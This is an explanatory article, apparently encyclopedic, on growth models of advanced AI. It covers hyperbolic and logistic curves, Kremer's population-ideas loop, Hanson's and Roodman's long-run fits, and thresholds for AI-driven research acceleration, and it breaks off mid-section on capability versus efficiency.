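# Economic and ecological models of advanced AI: accelerating growth, new niches and competition between machines and humans

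## The growth curves and ecological ideas behind the models

Economic and ecological models of advanced AI are sets of equations that describe what happens to technology, output and jobs once machines can do much of the work that people do, including the research that leads to better machines. The models draw on economics for how labour, equipment and ideas combine to produce output, and how fast ideas accumulate. They draw on ecology for how many individuals a place can feed, and what happens to two species that need the same food. The two fields fit together because both start from feedback, since more rabbits have more baby rabbits and more knowledge often leads to more discoveries.

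### One equation, several curves

Let A stand for the size of whatever is growing, which might be a population, the output of a country or the capability of an AI system. A large family of models describes its growth with one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

The left side is the amount that A gains per year at a given moment. The constant k sets the pace, and the power p sets how strongly growth depends on A's present size. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is k times A to the power p − 1. As A grows, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

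When p = 1, the percentage growth rate is k whatever the size of A. This is exponential growth, and each doubling takes the same time, as with money earning fixed interest. When p is below 1, the percentage rate falls as A rises. A may still grow forever, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. At p = 0, for example, A gains the same amount each year, so its graph is a straight line. When p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with A, and the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. This is hyperbolic growth. In these models, the singularity is only the date at which the curve becomes vertical, though futurists also use the word more broadly.

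The logistic curve, the S-shape familiar from biology textbooks, is the exponential case with a brake:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

K is a ceiling on A. While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. The table shows how many years each doubling takes if A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so growth starts at about 10% a year in every column.

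| A grows from | p = ½ | p = 1 (exponential) | Logistic, ceiling K = 20 | p = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 1.25 |
| 8 to 16 | 23.4 | 6.9 | 17.9 | 0.63 |
| 16 to 32 | 33.1 | 6.9 | never | 0.31 |

In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, add up to 10 years, so the singularity falls in year 10.

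The early rows differ little. With p = 1.1, the singularity arrives in year 100, but after the first ten years A is 2.87, compared with 2.72 for a plain exponential. Any real measurement of technology is noisy enough to hide that gap. An exponential, the bottom of an S-curve and a slow hyperbola can therefore fit a decade of data about equally well, even though they differ greatly a century later.

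*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, expresses doubt that anyone in the field thinks a real quantity will reach infinity. The usual view is that some neglected limit will slow growth before the date when the curve would become infinite, as overcrowding slows the growth of a rabbit population. A hyperbola can still be the best description of growth up to that point, a period that may be short in years but may cover a huge range of capability.

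The same essay points out that super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, need not end in a singularity. If kA log A replaces kA^p, each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to that rate, instead of multiplying it as the power law does. The doubling times then shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, a series whose sum has no limit, so A grows ever faster but never reaches infinity in a finite time.

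### Inputs, outputs and substitutes

Economists usually derive growth in A from a production function, a rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. For a bakery, the inputs are bakers' hours, ovens and flour, and the output is loaves.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If a gardener uses 1% more water and picks 0.3% more tomatoes, the elasticity of tomatoes with respect to water is 0.3. Percentages don't depend on units, which helps when the output is something like "capability" that has no natural unit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that when output equals an input raised to a fixed power, the elasticity is that power. The p in the growth equation is therefore the percentage by which A's yearly gain rises when A is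 1% larger.

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, uses a production function for a whole economy. Output is a technology level multiplied by labour, computers and all other capital, each raised to its own power. In his worked example the powers are 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for ordinary computers and 0.5 for other capital, so 1% more labour brings 0.25% more output.

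The elasticity of substitution is a separate quantity that measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A taxi firm with ten drivers and ten cars gains almost nothing from an eleventh car, because cars are a very poor substitute for drivers.

Its size matters a lot once one input becomes abundant. Suppose two inputs carry equal weight, and a firm with one unit of each produces one unit of output. One input then grows to 100 units while the other stays at one.

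- If the two are perfect substitutes, output rises to 50.5.
- If the elasticity of substitution is 1, output rises to 10, and it would keep rising with more of the abundant input.
- If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output rises to 1.98. It can never pass 2, even with an infinite amount of the abundant input.

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, the scarce input comes to limit output. In AI research, machine labour might be abundant while human judgement or computing power for experiments is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues treat both human judgement and computing power as possible bottlenecks.

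### The research equation

The growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow at a faster percentage rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this, and he proposed a modified model. In the notation common in recent work on AI, its central equation is:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

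A is now the level of technology, L the amount of research labour, and δ the productivity of a researcher.

Lambda (λ), which is at most 1, accounts for effort lost when laboratories run the same experiment or researchers spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce about 1.68 times as much progress per year. Beta (β), which is greater than zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 1.5, then once technology has doubled, the same researchers achieve a percentage growth rate about 35% of what it was.

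With those two illustrative values, each doubling of technology requires four times as many researchers to keep the growth rate steady. More generally, the required growth in researchers depends on the ratio λ/β, written r and known as the returns to research effort. It is the percentage gain in technology from a 1% increase in cumulative research effort. Here r is 0.5, so a research workforce that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year. If the workforce stops growing, technological growth gradually fades. That is why long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth.

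AI enters the equation through L, the labour term. If software can do research, better technology means more effective researchers, so A affects its own growth a second time through L. Michael Kremer's 1993 model of the long human past has a similar loop, in which better technology feeds a larger population and a larger population has more ideas. Growth accelerates if the total elasticity is above 1. Whether the loop is strong enough to push it past that threshold depends on the values of λ and β, which cannot be determined from the equation alone.

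### Food, room and rivals

Ecologists call the ceiling K in the logistic curve the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources can sustain. An island whose grass regrows fast enough to feed 1,000 rabbits has a carrying capacity of 1,000 rabbits. Faster breeding gets the population to that limit sooner but doesn't raise it. In the economic analogy, the population may be people living on wages or machines running on electricity and chips, and the carrying capacity is the number that those resources can sustain.

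A niche is the set of resources and conditions on which a population can live. In the 1950s the ecologist Robert MacArthur watched five species of warbler in the spruce woods of the north-eastern United States. All five are small insect-eating birds of similar build, but each fed mostly in a different part of the tree. In the economic analogy, a niche is a task or market that can support a worker, a firm or a machine. New niches can also appear, as car repair did after the invention of the car.

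Competitive exclusion occurs when two populations live on the same limiting resource and one eliminates the other. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated it in the 1930s with two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, which he fed on bacteria. Each species thrived alone, but when he grew them together, one died out. The Lotka-Volterra equations, which add the rival's numbers to the braking term of the logistic curve, give the exact conditions under which one population excludes the other. The economic counterpart is a machine that does the same task as a worker for less money, in a market where customers care only about the price.

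The analogy between species and workers is imperfect. Unlike a *Paramecium* without bacteria, which dies, a typist who loses that work can learn another job, and may own shares in the company that makes the word processors. Whether people who lose their niche also lose their livelihood therefore depends partly on what they own. In Hanson's model, human wages can collapse while human incomes rise rapidly, provided that people keep a fixed fraction of all capital.

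### From a letter to the editor to growth theory

The ecological version of the idea is older by a century. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, later a novelist, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in the Christchurch newspaper The Press. He described machines as a new kingdom of life and as humanity's successors, bred by people much as natural selection breeds animals, and he called for every machine to be destroyed. He expected watches to drive clocks extinct, but clocks survived, presumably because wall clocks and pocket watches fill different niches. He also thought machines would depend on people to reproduce for a long time, which makes the letter an early description of mutualism, a relationship in which two populations each do better than they would without the other.

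The feedback loop in these models comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or another input runs short.

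Twenty years later, Solomonoff (1985) expressed the loop as equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In his model, a fixed amount of money is spent on machine researchers each year, and the cost of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the whole research community, human and artificial. The community's growth then depends on the square of its size, which is the p = 2 case. If the yearly budget is enough to buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at starting prices, the equations reach infinity after 11.11 years. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mark the point where equations stop being valid, and instead estimated growth by a factor of at least 100 over the period.

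Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that artificial organisms would evolve extremely fast because their makers, and eventually the organisms themselves, could redesign the next generation on purpose instead of relying on random mutations. They also described a simulation in which small programs could run only where the computer's memory held enough of a "resource" that flowed in at a steady rate, like sunshine. The inflow set the carrying capacity, with a low rate producing a desert and a high rate a jungle. Hanson, who had been writing about machine labour since the 1990s, brought the subject into standard growth theory with a model in which machines raise wages while they do a few jobs and can lower wages once they do most of them. He cites the horse as a precedent, because carriages complemented horses' work and cars replaced it.

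The models based on this work address two questions. The first is whether AI that improves AI would speed up technological progress with the number of researchers, the supply of chips and every other outside input held fixed, or whether new ideas becoming harder to find and scarce inputs would slow it down again. The second is whether these machines would open new niches for people and other machines or take over the niches people already occupy.

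## Population, ideas and carrying capacity in the long-run record

For most of the human past, the same model describes economic growth and population ecology. Land set a carrying capacity for people, but inventions could raise it, and larger populations invented more. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) puts this feedback loop into equations and checks it against population estimates going back a million years.

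### Kremer's loop, step by step

Start with farmers on a fixed amount of land. Output Y depends on technology A and population N:

$$Y = A N^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less food than the one before. Dividing output by N gives income per person, which is A divided by N to the power 1 − α. Income per person therefore rises with better technology and falls as the population grows.

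Kremer then borrows an assumption from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population grows until food runs short. Above some income per person, call it m, births exceed deaths. Below m, deaths exceed births. If population adjusts quickly, it settles where income equals m:

$$N = \left(\frac{A}{m}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This N is the carrying capacity, and technology raises it. Kremer's generous estimate of 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, is one third, which makes the outer exponent 3. Doubling the level of technology then supports eight times as many people, all as poor as before. History roughly fits this pattern. Jones (1999) writes in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* that living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years, while technology improved and population grew a lot.

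Next come the ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. So technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to the number of people:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = gN$$

Here g is research productivity per person. From the carrying-capacity formula, a 1% gain in technology brings a gain of 1/(1 − α) percent in population. Putting the two together:

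$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}N$$

Population grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with a power of 2. Crowding speeds up growth here, whereas it slows growth in the logistic curve.

The simple version assumes that ideas never get harder to find, but the result does not depend on that assumption. If the Jones equation replaces Kremer's idea equation, population's growth rate is proportional to N raised to the power λ − β(1 − α). Growth accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, exceeds land's share of one third. With the illustrative r of 0.5 from the previous section, progress would slow if population were fixed, but a Malthusian population would grow faster and faster. This is because a Malthusian population rises with the cube of technology, so modest technical gains lead to many more inventors.

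### The population record and the rising seas

Kremer's estimates come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, with older guesses for the time before 10,000 BC and United Nations figures for the twentieth century.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
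| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across all 37 periods in the data, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more yearly growth. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. Using only the periods after 200 BC gives nearly the same slope.

But many things rose over those millennia, so Kremer looked for a test that doesn't depend on time. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, where hunter-gatherers had boomerangs and polished stone tools.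 Tasmania had neither, and its people had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

Kremer calculates that chance alone would rank the five regions in this order once in 120 tries. That is decent evidence for the idea half of the loop, though five regions are few, and a large landmass also offers more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The quantities fit less well. Kremer chose a value of g/(1 − α) that reproduces the Old World's density in 1500, and then predicted the others:

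| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | (matched) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The ranking deserves more weight than the numbers. The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The chosen value is also about six times the one that the population record implies, and it would have made the Old World's population infinite around 1573. Kremer suggests several possible reasons, such as an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC, and he is surprised that such a crude model does this well.

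### Friday, 13 November 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had found the same pattern three decades earlier, without the economics. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that animals mostly compete with one another, so crowding slows them down, while people communicate and can work together against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

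$$N = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - \text{year})^{0.99}}$$

The population estimates deviate from the curve by about 7% on average. The formula's denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years, which would make the population infinite. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says our descendants would be "squeezed to death". 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and a profile in the University of Illinois alumni association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. Extended backwards, the curve puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

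The formula remained fairly accurate into the 1990s. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the actual population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, halfway to doomsday. By 2019, however, the formula required growth of about 13% a year, while the actual rate was about 1%, according to United Nations data cited by Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. For early October 2026, five weeks before the doomsday date, the formula gives 1.7 trillion people, compared with an actual population of a little over 8 billion.

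### Why income stopped turning into births

Kremer's fuller model explains the failure. A human population can only grow so fast, however much food there is. While technology improved slowly, population growth kept pace and absorbed the gains. Once technology improved faster than people could multiply, income per person had to rise. At high incomes, people have fewer children, because higher wages make the hours spent raising a child more expensive and parents spend more on educating each one. Demographers call this change to small families the demographic transition.

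Roodman reports that worldwide fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, dates the break in the feedback loop to about 1880, when more output stopped leading to more people, and observes that economic growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. World population growth peaked much later, in the 1960s, because the demographic transition reached most poor countries long after it began in rich ones.

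The demographic transition broke the link from output to population in Kremer's loop. The planet's carrying capacity kept rising, but the human population stopped growing to fill it, as a rabbit population would, and people took the gains as higher living standards instead. Without that link, steady progress depends on whatever growth remains in the number of researchers, as in Jones's model.

### Hanson's growth modes

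A smooth hyperbola is one way to model the long-run record. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) instead describes world output as growing exponentially for a long time, until a faster mode of growth appears and takes over. Hanson's preferred fit has three such modes.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Date it came to dominate | Times faster than the mode before |
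|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 |

If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision is illusory. Only two of the factors behind it come from economic transitions, because the factor for hunting compares hunting with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. Hanson's other fit in the same paper, which adds four exponentials together, matches the data almost equally well and puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years.

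His dates for the next transition are even less precise. Some methods give 1976 or 1996, which had already passed when he wrote, and others give years between 2067 and 2120. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry also looks too short. The preferred fit implies growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020, enough to double output in 12 or 13 years. In Roodman's figures, the last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

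### Roodman's random paths

Roodman went back to the hyperbola and added chance. Earlier work usually fitted a smooth curve and treated the distance from each data point as error. In Roodman's model, luck changes the path itself, so a plague that delays an invention also delays everything that would have followed from it. Loosely:

$$\text{growth rate of } Y = sY^{B} + \delta + \text{random shock}$$

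Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is usually negative because things wear out and people lose knowledge. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of output. If B were zero, growth would be exponential on average. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so the part of growth that comes from reinvestment rises by nearly half each time output doubles.

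When Roodman's model starts from output in 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of its possible futures. Other choices of data move this median date to 2041 or 2060. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) had used a different method and arrived at 2052, plus or minus ten years. Roodman's model puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10⁶⁹. No forecast deserves that much confidence, and Roodman doesn't claim it. He grants that infinite output "seems crazy" and conflicts with physics. He concludes from the fit that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. It could speed up greatly, with AI the most plausible cause, or collapse if growth destroys a natural resource that it needs.

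### Bad data, few transitions and a long slowdown

All of these fits depend on later estimates of population rather than records from the time, and the estimates share sources. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on the McEvedy and Jones atlas for figures before 1500. Kremer used the atlas directly, Hanson's output series depends on it through Kremer's data, and Roodman used both the atlas and Maddison, so agreement among the three confirms very little. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable, because Roodman filled most gaps in income data before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population.

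Whether population growth accelerated before 1500 depends on the estimate for AD 1. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by about 0.061% a year from then to 1500, so growth accelerated. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of the table's 170 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed. An error of that size is quite possible, since Roodman uses an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% for that date.

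Kremer argues that random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it, because an estimate that is too low makes growth from that date look too fast, and so makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He adds that the atlas's compilers seem to have pictured history as bursts of growth after great inventions, so they had no reason to bias their guesses towards hyperbolic growth. Roodman reran his fit with the ancient figures raised and then lowered, by a factor of almost three at the earliest dates, and the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. This covers errors in the same direction throughout, but not separate errors at separate dates, which is the problem in AD 1.

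Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* builds on this weakness, arguing that a step change fits the record as well as a hyperbola does. Growth would then have been slow and uneven before the industrial revolution and fast after it, without steadily accelerating in either period. One commenter, apparently Roodman, replied that any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, can fit any data if it includes an unexplained error term, so a rival theory needs a proper statistical model too. He also conceded that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

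Kremer's tests give mixed evidence on whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. The link between population and its growth rate shows up in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before either industrialized. Yet when he ends his data in 1960, he finds a break at 1800. Garfinkel seems right that the time series can't settle the question. The isolated regions are better evidence that population matters for ideas, but they can't settle it either. If growth is smoothly hyperbolic, further acceleration is the normal course of events, but if it moves in jumps, further acceleration depends on another rare transition, and two past examples are far too few to predict when that will happen.

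The strongest objection to the dates is that growth has slowed since about 1960. A hyperbola with Roodman's B and a singularity in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth averaged under 4% over the previous two decades. Roodman answers that economists have no simple theory of why growth in the leading countries has been so steady, so the steadiness could be temporary. The usual explanation for the steadiness is population growth, but in the United States population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at an average of about 1.7%.

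Kremer's answer is stronger because the model that produces the acceleration also predicts its end. But accepting it means giving up the dates 2026, 2047 and 2052, which all come from equations in which growth keeps rising with size. The demographic transition is the reason to doubt that it still does.

### Workers that output can buy

Greater wealth no longer leads people to have more children, but it can buy more computers. If machines could do research, higher output would again lead to more researchers, and so to more ideas. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* lists this among three arguments that sufficiently advanced AI could push world growth above 30% a year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise suggests that limits set by human fertility might not apply once machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. Alexander's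 *1960* (2019) also suggests that AI could turn money into researchers.

The historical record supports part of this. It suggests that growth can accelerate for a very long time when more output supports more workers, who produce more ideas, which raise output again, even if ideas get harder to find. Restoring this loop with machines would also remove the limit that human biology placed on its speed, as world population never grew by much more than 2% a year.

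People have invested output in machines since the industrial revolution, yet income per person in the leading countries has grown by only about 2% a year since 1900. Looms and tractors added to human muscle but didn't produce ideas. To complete Kremer's loop, machines have to replace people in research itself, including whichever parts of it hold up the rest. Someone also has to keep paying for more machines, whereas population in Malthus's model grows without such investment. The threshold would change too. An r above one third was enough for farmers on fixed land because each 1% gain in technology fed 3% more people. For machine researchers, the threshold depends on how many more of them a 1% gain in technology provides, and on whether they can run on existing chips or need new ones.

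## When AI that improves AI speeds itself up

An AI company with a fixed stock of chips gains fewer researchers from better technology than Kremer's farmers did. If better software halves the computing power needed for a day of research, the same chips can do twice as much research. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore adds only 1% to the research workforce, so the threshold for r is 1, three times as high as it was for farmers.

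### The threshold for software

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software. Let C be the computing power available for this research, and A the efficiency of the software, meaning the amount of research that one unit of computing power performs. Research labour L is then C times A. Putting this into the Jones equation gives:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

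With C fixed, the yearly gain depends only on A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if that power is above 1, which requires λ > β, or r = λ/β > 1. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the growth rate by λ percent because it supplies more researchers, and lowers it by β percent because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains the same derivation but uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, its r is 1.25, while λ/β is 1.5. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values aren't interchangeable.

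The table compares two cases. In both, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

| Doubling of efficiency | Years if λ = 0.75 (r = 1.5) | Years if λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| Third | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| Fifth | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| Tenth | 0.21 | 1.87 |
| First ten together | 5.2 | 13.9 |
| All doublings together | 6.3 | no limit |

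When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into 6.3 years. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, so efficiency still grows without limit, but at a falling percentage rate.

The r = 0.8 case is a counterexample to Good's claim that an explosion must follow once machines are better than people at designing machines. AI does all the research and always succeeds in building something better, yet there is no explosion. The ability to design a better machine only guarantees that A keeps rising. Improvements can even continue forever without adding up to much. If a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

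The derivation also assumes that λ stays the same as the research workforce grows. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers only help if there are enough useful tasks to do at the same time. If λ falls instead, r may start above 1 and later drop below it. The author still thinks that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

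A measures only how efficiently AI does research, not how intelligent it is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Adding up the loops

While people still do part of the research, 1% better AI adds less than 1% to the total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues offer a general method for such cases. They draw an arrow from each quantity to everything it helps produce and label it with the elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. The sum over all loops is the percentage by which yearly progress in algorithms rises when the algorithms are 1% better. The acceleration is self-sustaining if this sum is above 1 with human labour and computing power fixed.

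Their basic model has two loops. In one, existing algorithms lead directly to new improvements, and the strength of this loop in the Jones model is 1 − β. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, which speeds up research. If research is fully automated, β is 0.5 and λ is 0.75, the direct loop has a strength of 0.5. In the core loop, a 1% gain in algorithms adds 1% to research effort, which adds 0.75% to progress, so its strength is 0.75. The two strengths add up to 1.25, the same as the power in the Jones derivation.

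Suppose people still do so much of the work that making AI 1% more capable adds only 0.5% to research effort. The core loop weakens to 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, the total falls to 0.875, and progress slows. With these values of λ and β, acceleration begins once making AI 1% more capable adds at least two thirds of a percent to research effort, which could happen before AI does all the work.

Because the elasticities multiply, a low one at any step weakens the whole loop. For example, excellent AI researchers contribute little if they have to wait for people to approve every experiment. The elasticities can also change as AI improves, so a total above 1 this year may fall below 1 next year.

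### Loops that run through the economy

More capable AI also brings in more money, some of which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens inside AI companies, whether or not AI has had much effect on the economy as a whole. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output pays for more research and progress in one sector helps research in the others.

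When software and chips both accumulate, the elasticities form a small matrix. This invented example starts from the r = 0.8 case, in which software alone does not accelerate:

| | Effect of 1% more efficient software | Effect of 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| On software's yearly gain | +0.9% | +0.4% |
| On yearly purchases of chips | +0.3% | +0.3% |

Software's effect on itself is 0.9 and that of chips is 0.3, so neither would accelerate alone, but each also helps the other. If efficiency rises by 1% and the stock of chips by 0.4%, software's yearly gain rises by 1.06% and chip purchases by 0.42%, which are about 1.06 times the rises in efficiency and the chip stock, respectively. This multiplier is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix, and Davidson and colleagues derive that growth accelerates if it exceeds 1. If the two figures in the bottom row were 0.1% instead of 0.3%, the eigenvalue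 would be 0.95 and growth would slow.

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. That timeline depends heavily on the calibration, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. The eigenvalue condition is more useful because it shows how a software loop too weak to cause acceleration alone can still contribute to it.

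### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Epidemiologists judge an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each patient infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

$$\text{reproduction number} = \frac{\text{gain} \times \text{share passed on}}{\text{hardening}}$$

The gain measures how much a small improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. The share passed on is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next system. Some of the gain is lost because some AI-generated ideas fail their tests or never make it into a finished model. Hardening measures how quickly research gets harder as AI advances. If Burtsev's number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the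 effect fades. In the fully automated Jones model, the gain is λ, the share passed on is 1 and the hardening is β, so Burtsev's number is r.

More money or computing power can speed up progress without changing r. With a λ of 0.4, doubling the number of chips makes progress 32% faster, but each doubling of efficiency still takes 7% longer than the last. A poorly funded laboratory with an r of 1.5 may look unimpressive for years even though its progress is accelerating. A steep curve on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of self-amplification. A better test would be whether each gain in research ability does more than the previous one to produce the next.

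Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback, using arbitrary points on an ability scale to represent human-level general intelligence and superintelligence. The formula gives the highest reproduction numbers in the table.

| Gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
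| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev picked values of the gain that produce different kinds of growth, and no one has measured the gain directly, so these are not forecasts. But the second row shows that feedback can bring superintelligence 22 years sooner even when it is far too weak to amplify itself. In the third row, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1, then falls below it again well before general intelligence. It falls because the model has a limited supply of ideas, which get harder to find as they are used up. A new research paradigm could extend the supply and start another burst.

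Laboratories also learn from one another through publications, shared software and people who change jobs. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.2 from improvements at each of the other two. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but together their reproduction number is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the group's improvements amplify themselves. If the laboratories differ, the group's reproduction number is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of transfers instead of this sum.

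In Burtsev's simulations, three open laboratories, all below the threshold, reach superintelligence in 12.6 years. Three secretive ones, including one that starts exactly at the threshold, take 16.5 years. The open group also uses 20% less effort. The sizes of the transfers are invented, so the simulations don't show that openness is faster in reality. But they do mean that a regulator who tested each company separately could find that none was amplifying itself and miss that the industry as a whole was.

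### Cheaper researchers and better ones

The formula L = CA treats many weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. With people and chips fixed, acceleration requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

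$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

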